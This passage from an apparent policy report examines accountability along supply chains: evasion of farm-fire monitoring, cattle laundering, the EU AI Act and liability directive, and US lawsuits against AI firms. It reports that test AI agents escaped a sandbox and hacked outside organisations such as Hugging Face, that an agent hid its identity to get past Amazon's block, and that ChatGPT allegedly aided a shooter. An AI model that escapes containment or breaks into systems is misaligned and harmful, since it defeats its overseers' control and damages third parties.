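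But the satellite data show only when fields burned, so the farmers' reasons have to be inferred. Some may have been avoiding officials on the ground, who could more easily see a fire in daylight. Others may harvest or bale during the day and burn what remains afterward. Farmers have changed their timing for innocent reasons before. After a 2009 groundwater policy delayed rice planting, the burning season moved about ten days later. The move to evening burning in Haryana had also begun by 2019, before the standard method existed, although governments were already using satellite counts.

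Waiting for straw to dry is a weaker explanation for later burning. Dew makes straw harder to light in the morning, but it also did in 2020, when most farmers burned soon after noon.

Ravindra Khaiwal, a public health researcher in Chandigarh, rejected the evasion claim. He argued that more than 95% of detected fires appear in the earlier satellite passes and that better enforcement explains the fall. His figure cannot rule out evasion because it covers only detected fires, and no pass detects a fire that burns from 5 pm to 8 pm.

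Many farmers are probably evading detection on purpose, but the evidence does not show how many. Their motive affects which remedy will work. If they fear patrols, evening patrols should deter them, but a better satellite would not unless officials acted on its data. Changing the monitoring hours would also help test whether farmers are evading detection, because those who are should shift their burning times again.

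### Drones and evening patrols

India changed its monitoring hours in 2026. In May, the Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM) ordered Punjab, Haryana and Uttar Pradesh to step up late-evening patrols and to assign an official to each group of up to 100 farmers, or up to 50 in villages with many fires. It then told states to use drones, preferably between 3 pm and 9 pm, according to Hindustan Times' *CAQM issues SOP on drones to Punjab, Haryana, Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan* (2026).

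Drones address the satellite system's delays and its difficulty in identifying fields. Satellite alerts are usually a day old, so the fire is out before anyone arrives, according to officials cited in Bajwa's *CAQM asks Punjab, Haryana to procure drones for real-time tracking* (2026). A drone crew can send officers while the field is still burning. Drone images also carry a time and a location, and ThePrint's *CAQM tells four states to check stubble burning incidents with drone-based surveillance* (2026) describes how states should match them to land maps to identify the field.

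The first season brought no clear success. Hindustan Times' *Delhi's smog came from farm fires lit after NASA's satellite passed* (2026) reports that an Indian weather satellite recorded a surge in evening burning in the four days before 1 November. Punjab's official count for the season rose 41% to 7,206, according to Hindustan Times' *Punjab logs highest number of farm fires with 41% hike* (2026). Farmers may have burned more, or patrols may have pushed some of them back towards midday, when the satellites could count their fires. The official count alone is not enough to tell which happened, but total burnt area and hourly data from geostationary satellites would help.

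Another option is to buy detailed commercial images every day, which would show fresh burn scars the morning after an evening fire. Rafiuddin and colleagues estimate that a month of these images for a whole state would cost more than a million dollars. India allotted about 36 billion rupees (roughly $400 million) to stubble management between 2018 and 2024, so the cost of measuring the results properly looks small by comparison.

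### Cattle that pass through clean ranches

Unlike fields, cattle move, and they can change hands several times before slaughter. In the Brazilian Amazon, one ranch often breeds a calf, another rears it and a third fattens it. In 2009 Greenpeace linked the largest meat companies to deforestation, and federal prosecutors took legal action against ranches and slaughterhouses in the state of Pará. Many slaughterhouses signed agreements with the prosecutors to stop buying from ranches with illegal clearing. JBS, Marfrig and Minerva, among the biggest, also promised Greenpeace that they would refuse cattle from any newly cleared land.

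The companies mostly checked only the ranch that sold them the animal, which left room for cattle laundering:

1. A rancher raises calves on illegally cleared land.
2. The rancher sells or moves them to a ranch with no recent clearing. Brazil requires a transit permit for each movement, mainly to control disease.
3. The clean ranch sells the grown cattle to a slaughterhouse, which compares that ranch's boundaries with deforestation maps and finds nothing wrong.

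Sometimes the animals never visit the clean ranch and are only recorded as passing through it. The earlier permits would reveal the route, but state authorities generally do not give buyers access to them.

Researchers led by Holly Gibbs of the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that in 2009, 36% of the ranches selling directly to JBS in Pará had recent deforestation, and by 2013 only 4% did. But a rancher JBS refused could still sell cattle to a neighbour it accepted.

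Jennifer Alix-Garcia and Gibbs then found that the agreements had no overall effect on deforestation. Clearing fell on properties that had joined the land register early, but rose on others by enough to offset the reduction. A later analysis by Samuel Levy and colleagues was more favourable, estimating that the large companies' commitments prevented about 7,000 square kilometres of deforestation across the Brazilian Amazon between 2010 and 2018. That was 15% of the clearing for cattle, plus or minus 8 percentage points. They estimated that about half of this clearing could have been prevented if every company had adopted such a commitment and fully carried it out.

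The two results differ partly because Levy and colleagues covered more years and a wider area. Even the favourable estimate is far smaller than the fall from 36% to 4% among JBS's suppliers. A regulator who judged the agreements by the companies' own purchases would have greatly overestimated their effect.

The remedy is to trace each animal through its whole life. JBS has opened an online platform for tracing its suppliers' own suppliers, but it depends on ranchers reporting the ranches they bought from. Brazil's government adopted a plan in December 2024 to give every animal an individual number by the end of 2032. This could close the gap if ranchers tag calves at birth. If they can wait until a calf reaches a clean ranch, the tag can hide where the calf came from.

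### Land that the records leave out

Ranchers can also evade checks by changing how they register their land. Brazil's rural land register relies on owners to draw their own boundaries, and state agencies have been slow to verify them. An owner can leave a cleared area out of the registered property, or register it as a separate farm, and then sell cattle from the part that appears free of clearing. The register still helps because buyers can compare the boundaries with old satellite images, and neighbours may object if the boundaries overlap theirs.

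Thailand's self-issued burn-free certificates have the same weakness, because an importer whose maize came from burned fields could list a plot where nobody burned. The yield check that feed mills can use on farmers, or a farm visit, might expose the lie.

Certifiers who work for the buyer face some pressure to be lenient, because a strict one may lose the contract. Random audits by a public agency would avoid this if the agency chose the plots.

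### Owners on paper

A case in Indonesia shows how a company can use ownership records to hide its ties to suppliers. APP, the paper company whose suppliers have twice received Singapore's haze notices, promised in 2013 to stop clearing natural forest. It long described many of its wood suppliers as independent. In 2017 the Associated Press examined corporate records and found that nearly all of the 27 suppliers APP called independent had ties to Sinar Mas, the conglomerate APP belongs to. Sinar Mas employees appeared as owners of several. The suppliers APP called independent included Bumi Mekar Hijau, which the Indonesian government had sued over fires.

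Employees who own shares in a supplier do not necessarily hold them for their employer, and APP maintained that the suppliers were independent. But holding shares through employees would help a group that wanted to avoid responsibility for fires. If the group's name is missing from the ownership records, a fire on a supplier's land does not count against the group's own pledge, and a court judgment applies only to the supplier's assets. The arrangement also weakens Singapore's presumption against companies that help to manage a landholder, because a prosecutor must first establish who manages it. Similarly, a customer banned by an AI provider can return through an account in someone else's name.

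Indonesia responded in 2018 with a presidential regulation that requires companies to declare their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control or profit from them. Companies make these declarations themselves, so a group that already has someone else holding its shares can have that person declared as the beneficial owner too. Eight years later, Singapore still had to demand details of business links from APP and nine other companies.

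Singapore's new assessors can examine who appoints a supplier's directors, who lends it money and who buys its wood. A corporate group would find these links harder to disguise than a list of shareholders, but the method is too new to have a track record.

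## European Union rules: duties and liability along the AI chain

After a fire, Singapore's assessors have to work out which company is behind a supplier. The European Union has tried to answer the equivalent question for AI in advance. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives duties to each company in the chain, and regulators can fine a company that neglects them even if nobody has been harmed. The fines do not go to victims, so an injured person needs a liability law to get compensation. For AI products, this will mainly be the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026.

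| | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before any harm | After an injury, or damage to property or data |
| Who brings the case | The EU's AI Office or a national authority | The injured person |
| Who receives the money | Public budgets | The injured person |
| When a modifier answers as the maker | It used more than a third of the original model's training compute | It changed what the product does and made it riskier |
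| Freely shared models | Fewer documents to prepare | Exempt if the release is non-commercial |

### What a provider must tell the firms that build on its model

The Act uses the word "provider" both for the company that trains a general-purpose model and for the company that builds a system on it. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, avoids the confusion by dividing the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (the application builders) and deployers. Every model provider has four basic duties:

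- It must keep technical documentation of the model's design, testing and limitations for regulators.
- It must give information about the model to the companies that build on it.
- It must have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The information that model providers give builders matters most for accountability along the chain. For example, a software firm that sells a tool for sorting job applications, built on someone else's model, has to assess the tool's risks. It can't do that without knowing how the provider tested the model and where the model fails. If the documents leave gaps, the firm can ask the provider for more. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises model providers, has opened a complaints channel for builders, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency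 requirements* (2026). A small firm may hesitate to use it against a supplier it depends on.

All four duties concern disclosure, so a provider can meet them by accurately disclosing a weakness and leaving it in the model. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and mitigate large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks, help with chemical weapons or loss of human control, and report serious incidents. These models include those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations).

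This leaves a gap for models below the threshold. If the job-application tool runs on a smaller model, the Act sets safety requirements for the tool's builder, while the model's provider has only documentation duties. In Laufer and colleagues' game, weak rules that applied only to the specialist backfired. The Act's documentation duties might prevent that by letting the builder see a model's weaknesses and choose a better one, but only if a better one exists at a price the builder can afford.

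Providers that openly release their model's weights with enough documentation have fewer documents to prepare, unless the model poses systemic risk. Teichmann explains that these providers lose control of the model, which moves the burden to whoever deploys it. It is still unclear how open a model must be to qualify. Too generous a reading would leave powerful free models lightly regulated, while too strict a one could discourage companies from releasing them.

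According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model provider remains responsible for its model when another company brings it to Europe inside a product, unless the provider explicitly excludes the EU market.

### When a modifier or deployer becomes a provider

Many companies adapt a model before using it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power to determine when an adapted model counts as a new one. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into training the original model. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification.

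Few modifiers will reach that level. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, the same amount associated with systemic risk. A specialist who used a thousandth of the original compute to fine-tune the model for a toymaker would be more than 300 times below the threshold.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, because the accidental loss of safeguards that Tse and colleagues described takes little of it. But the Commission wants to spare small companies, and a low compute threshold would burden thousands of harmless projects. Teichmann would prefer criteria such as how far the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the modifier has given it a high-risk use. These would track the danger better, though a small firm would have to test its model thoroughly just to learn whether the rules applied to it.

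The Act classifies finished systems by their use instead of by compute. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The builder of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the builder's instructions, oversee and monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it proves dangerous.

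Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the builder's duties in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that buys a general office chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants would be in the third situation. The chatbot's original supplier would normally have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The supplier can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its usage policy, even if it never checks whether customers obey. The employer would then have duties it may not know about and lack the documents it needs to fulfil them.

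### What changed in the summer of 2026

Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. A package of amendments known as the AI omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them six days before many were due to start. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for uses such as CV sorting moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for some other systems moved to 2028. The omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

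The omnibus did not delay the duties of model providers, which have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce them by demanding information and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million. Singapore's haze fines have a fixed maximum regardless of company size.

Other rules became enforceable on the same day. Companies must ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, label deepfakes, and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The AI Office enforces these rules for systems that run on their maker's own model, such as ChatGPT, while national authorities enforce them for most others. If a toymaker builds on OpenAI's model, a national authority is responsible for the toy and the AI Office for the model, so each sees only part of the chain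 unless they share what they find.

The AI Office's first big case concerns events inside the providers' own laboratories. The Office has sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents being tested at the two companies hacked outside organisations, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed the requests in Dublin on 14 October. They covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had already received documents the companies volunteered and found them insufficient.

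Accounts differ on when the Commission sent its requests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said the Commission sent requests about three weeks after 2 August and that Meta reportedly received one too. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the hacks to October. There may have been more than one round.

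People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the hacks happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

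Whatever the AI Office decides, the case will not settle how far a provider is responsible for what its customers do, but it has already shown that the office can get companies to reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, whereas most of the companies that received Singapore's notices in 2015 had not replied months later. OpenAI and Anthropic have a good reason to cooperate because they sell to customers across Europe, while a plantation company in Sumatra may have no business in Singapore to lose.

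### An injury claim under the new directive

Suppose a family in Germany buys a new talking toy bear in January 2027. A company in Singapore makes the bear, which runs on an American provider's hosted model. The bear tells a five-year-old where families keep their matches and how to strike one. The child starts a fire that burns a neighbour's arm and destroys her furniture, and her losses come to €200,000.

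The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. It ends the old argument about software by defining it as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The neighbour's case against the toy's maker would go roughly like this:

1. **She finds someone to sue in Europe.** Because the toymaker is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the toymaker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue the firm that stores and ships the toys. If she can't identify any of them, the shop itself is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month.
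2. **She asks for evidence.** Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the toymaker to disclose what it holds, such as the bear's settings and its record of the conversation. The toymaker may even have to compile documents that do not yet exist. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the bear was defective.
3. **She proves the defect.** In judging how safe the bear should be, the court takes into account who will use it and how children predictably behave. A warning on the box does not make an otherwise defective toy safe. The court also presumes a defect if the toy broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned.
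4. **She proves causation.** If the defect typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes the link.

If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The defendant can rebut every presumption, as under Singapore's haze law.

The first step would help with products like My Baby Bunny, the plush toy whose maker the BBC could not find. The toy was on sale in Britain, outside the EU, but if an EU shop had sold it under the new directive, the shop would have had to name its supplier or compensate the victim itself. An online marketplace would face the same choice only if shoppers would reasonably think the seller was the marketplace or a trader it controlled.

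### Reaching the model provider

The neighbour may also have a claim against the American provider, because the directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the product defective. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to function. The European Parliament and Council give voice assistants as an example in the directive's preamble, and the model behind a talking bear has a similar function.

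Each liable company can owe the full amount. If the toymaker has only €50,000, the neighbour can collect the other €150,000 from the provider, whose claim against the toymaker would be worthless. The provider's contract with the toymaker cannot reduce what the neighbour receives, but the companies can agree on how to divide the compensation between themselves.

The provider has a strong defence. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. The provider would argue that its model was safe enough for adults and that the toymaker chose to put it in a bear. The outcome might depend on the record of the conversation. The defence looks weak if the toymaker had told the model that it was speaking to a five-year-old and the model explained how to strike a match anyway. It looks much better if the toymaker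 had told the model nothing about children or had instructed it to answer every question.

The neighbour may have trouble getting the evidence to answer this defence. The directive lets her demand documents from a defendant, but its rules do not cover third parties. If she sues only the toymaker, she may not be able to get the provider's safety tests and logs. This gives her a reason to sue both companies, but she must present enough facts to make her claim against the provider plausible before she can ask for its documents. None of the presumptions helps her establish which company's model was running in the bear that day, so she depends on the toymaker's records for that.

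As a second defence, the provider could argue that a sentence about matches is mere information, which the preamble excludes, like the content of an e-book. The neighbour could reply that she is complaining about the software that produced the sentence for a small child. She could add that, under the same preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Her reply seems the better one, because otherwise strict liability would hardly apply to chatbots. But no court has yet applied the directive.

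The provider could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to show for a talking bear in 2027, because consumer groups had already published tests that found the same fault in other toys. EU countries may abolish this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it.

The directive also gives companies a reason to keep records. If the law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't, the court presumes that it is defective. This partly addresses the worry that a provider liable only for traced harms will prefer to keep no logs. But the presumption applies only where the law requires logging. The AI Act's logging rule covers high-risk systems, and the omnibus has postponed it.

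### Which losses, modifiers and open models fall outside

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. Neither a woman rejected by a CV-sorting tool because of her sex nor someone who loses savings by following a chatbot's advice can claim under it. Companies cannot claim either, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI.

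EU product liability law also holds manufacturers and sellers liable, but generally not those who misuse a product. If a hospital carelessly misuses a diagnostic tool that has no defect, the patient must rely on national law and will usually need to prove that the hospital was at fault.

Modifiers face a stricter test here than under the AI Act. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, becomes its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's purpose or performance in a way the maker did not foresee and makes the product more dangerous. The specialist who fine-tuned a model with a thousandth of its original compute would not be a provider under the AI Act, but could be strictly liable for resulting injuries if the fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards.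 The original provider may also remain liable if the specialist used the provider's own fine-tuning service, because a maker that authorises a change keeps control under the directive.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A university laboratory that posts a research model online would normally be exempt, for example. If the toymaker had used such a model, the neighbour could sue the toymaker, but not the model's developer, for defects in the model.

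Liability is harder to predict for companies that publish open weights. OpenAI charges nothing for gpt-oss-120b, but the directive also covers products that companies give away in the course of business. A court might decide that a free model is a commercial product if it advertises a company's paid services. Some open-weight licences also forbid certain uses, so those models may not qualify as open-source software. If courts read the open-source exemption broadly, victims of open-weight models will often be able to sue only a small deployer, which brings back the judgment-proof problem. A narrow reading would expose developers to claims over copies that they can no longer correct.

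### The AI Liability Directive and the fight over reviving it

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 was meant for people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have covered fault-based claims, including claims against companies that use AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the first of its two main parts would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. The second would have let courts presume a causal link, so that a victim who had proved the company's fault would not have had to show exactly how the fault affected the AI's output.

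This might have helped the woman whom the CV-sorting tool rejected, because she could have asked for the tool's documentation even before suing. The presumption would still have required her to prove fault under national law, and Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises the proposal for leaving basic terms such as fault and duty of care undefined. It also questions an exemption for cases in which a person made the final decision with the AI's advice. An employer might have used this exemption by having a manager click "approve" on each rejection.

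The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it in October. Parliament's internal market committee had by then called the law premature and unnecessary. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the file, had defended it, arguing that companies would otherwise face 27 national liability laws. In December 2025 Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court.

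The argument resumed on 22 October 2026, when the European Parliament debated global AI rules. Socialists and Greens asked for new liability legislation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes and asked why AI companies should be different. She also wants the law to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

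Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. She argued that Europe can't shape global rules while its developers fall behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments for the withdrawal and said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

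Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the new directive will treat an AI product that injures someone much like an exploding charger. Her case is stronger for testing, because the directive covers only products that a company has put on the market or into use, which excludes harm from a model that escapes from a laboratory. Kokalari appeals to the AI Act, but Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate it, has pointed out that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. Kokalari's advice to wait has some merit, since nobody has yet brought a case under the new directive, and its presumptions may help victims more than its critics expect.

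Bringing back the 2022 text would also do little to hold model providers accountable. Its disclosure rule covered high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model does not count as high-risk until somebody puts it to a high-risk use. A study for Parliament in September 2024 recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose models and turning it into a broader law on software liability. That version would reach model providers directly, but the national governments that refused to accept the narrower one would have to agree to it.

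## United States lawsuits and bills: how far up the chain courts have gone

The United States has no national statute like the EU's directive. People harmed by AI rely mostly on state negligence and product liability law, and on federal statutes written for other problems. Judges decide case by case how far up the chain these laws reach. None of the cases below has produced a final judgment that makes a model provider pay for what another business did, but the early rulings show which arguments judges are willing to consider. The table begins with the company closest to the harm.

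| Case | Source of the harm | Company sued | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI's own agents, during testing | The model provider | Filed in November 2026 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Software that employers used to screen applicants | The software's vendor | Judge let the claim proceed |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | An AI agent that shoppers sent to Amazon's site | The agent's maker | Appeal court rejected an order against Perplexity |
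| Florida State University shooting suit | A gunman who had allegedly consulted ChatGPT | The model provider | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss it |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Another company's chatbot | Google, as an alleged supplier | Judge let the claim proceed, then the parties settled |

### The Hugging Face intrusion and public nuisance

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental AI agents, models that can take actions on a computer, in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated. One escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices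 and give up the profits from them. The state also seeks civil penalties under its Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

No toymaker or user stood between OpenAI and the damage, so this case depends on OpenAI's own precautions. In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, as Johnson reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it does not help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because a problem every laboratory knew about could hardly have surprised it.

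The state's main claim is public nuisance, which began in medieval English law and means an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as clean air or the use of a road. When thousands of people breathe the same smoke, each person's loss is usually too small, and too hard to separate from everyone else's, to justify a lawsuit. A public official can sue for all of them and ask the court to stop the smoke at its source, without proving whose illness it caused.

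In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the US Supreme Court sided with Georgia against two companies whose smelters just over the border in Tennessee were killing Georgia's forests with sulphur fumes. Like Singapore, Georgia could not regulate polluters outside its territory. But it had only two smelters to deal with, while Singapore's haze comes from thousands of fires.

Lawyers have since brought public nuisance claims against manufacturers, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a judgment against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them. By the Oklahoma court's reasoning, a nuisance claim would be stronger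 against a provider that hosts its model, and so keeps control of it, than against one that has released the weights.

Bonta still has to show that a hack of one private company interfered with a public right. He argues that a future loss of control could put any service that relies on a computer or the internet at risk. A judge may find that too speculative, though Bonta also alleges 80 known incidents, which would make a repeat easier to believe. Getting evidence is also difficult. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A private victim without the power to subpoena before suing would be in a weaker position.

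### Workday as the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

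Federal laws against discrimination in hiring cover employers and their "agents". Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers had handed Workday the traditional task of rejecting applicants, as Mobley alleged, it did not matter that software did it instead of a human recruiter. But an employer that sorts applicants with an ordinary spreadsheet has not delegated anything to the spreadsheet's maker. In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

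The rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated, but they offer victims of discrimination a way to bring claims. The EU's directive does not cover these victims. Vicarious liability usually makes an employer liable for its agent's actions, but here the agent can be held directly liable for its own part in the decision.

The theory probably doesn't extend beyond the vendor, however. If Workday had built its tool on another company's model, employers would have delegated the screening to Workday and nothing to the model's provider, which might not know that its model was sorting CVs. A rejected applicant would need a different theory to hold that provider liable.

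### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent acts

Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an agent that can carry out requests such as buying toilet paper on Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, but Perplexity continued to let customers use it there and got around Amazon's block by not sending the text that would identify the agent. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

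On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that order. Techdirt's *Negligence stories* quotes the judges' view that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The shopper who gave the instruction therefore accessed Amazon's site, not the company that built the agent. Under this reading, a customer who tells an agent to break into a system might be a hacker, but the agent's maker might not be.

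The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it does not end the case. It also does not cover cases where no user gave an instruction. The hacking law requires intent, and no person decided to break in to Hugging Face, so lawyers generally think charges against OpenAI are unlikely. They say the same of Anthropic, whose models entered other companies' systems during tests after a setup mistake. Courts did convict Robert Morris for a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that he released in 1988, but he meant it to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the sandbox.

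Besides suing under the hacking law, a victim can sue a company for negligence if it carelessly lets its agents escape. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University. The student charged with the murders has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other claims. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the student plan the attack, and that OpenAI should have designed it to alert someone when police might need to investigate (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). In August a survivor also sued OpenAI, along with more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor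 sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026).

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

Whether OpenAI could have known depends on whether a court looks at each question separately or at the whole conversation. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral answers to questions that were not obviously murderous. Some were ordinary on their own, such as when the student union was busiest. But the sequence alleged in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026) looks very different because it includes a question about how many people the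 student would have to kill to become notorious and another, minutes before the attack, about how to operate a handgun. OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, so the whole exchange passed through its systems.

Even if OpenAI could have noticed the danger, American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime, though courts make exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows that a patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Joshi's lawyers could argue that a company able to read a user's plans is in a position similar to the therapist's.

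The comparison has limits, because a therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI would have to search an enormous number of conversations. Many people who ask about massacres are students or novelists, and a broad duty to report them would send police to innocent people's homes. A duty that applied only once the company's systems or staff had identified a specific threat would avoid much of that. A stalking victim's suit in California relies on such knowledge, alleging that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

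### Florida's own complaint

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint's many examples include the shooting, teenage suicides and wrong medical advice. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, four of its ten counts allege deceptive or unfair practices. Negligence and product liability account for two counts each, and the last two allege a public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, plus damages and an order to change the product.

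The deceptive-practices counts avoid much of the difficulty in Joshi's suit. They concern what OpenAI told the public, so the state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused the shooting. It can point to advertisements that present ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, and to the lack of an age check on the free version. But because the remedy is tied to the advertising, a provider could reduce its exposure by promising less and leaving the model unchanged.

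Boone reports that at least eight states besides California had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by mid-November. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own consumer product, so OpenAI is both the model's provider and its deployer in these suits. A victory for the states would not settle who is liable when a toymaker builds on the same model and the toy causes harm.

### Google and another company's chatbot

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to that question. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. Garcia sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies. The company's two founders had developed an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, at Google, and left to start their own company after Google refused to release it, citing its safety policies.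 Google later sold the new company computing services, then licensed its model and rehired its founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Google asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the claims because it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court let two theories proceed.

The first treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law a component maker is liable in either of two situations:

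1. The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
2. The component maker substantially participated in building it into the finished product, and the combination was defective and caused the harm.

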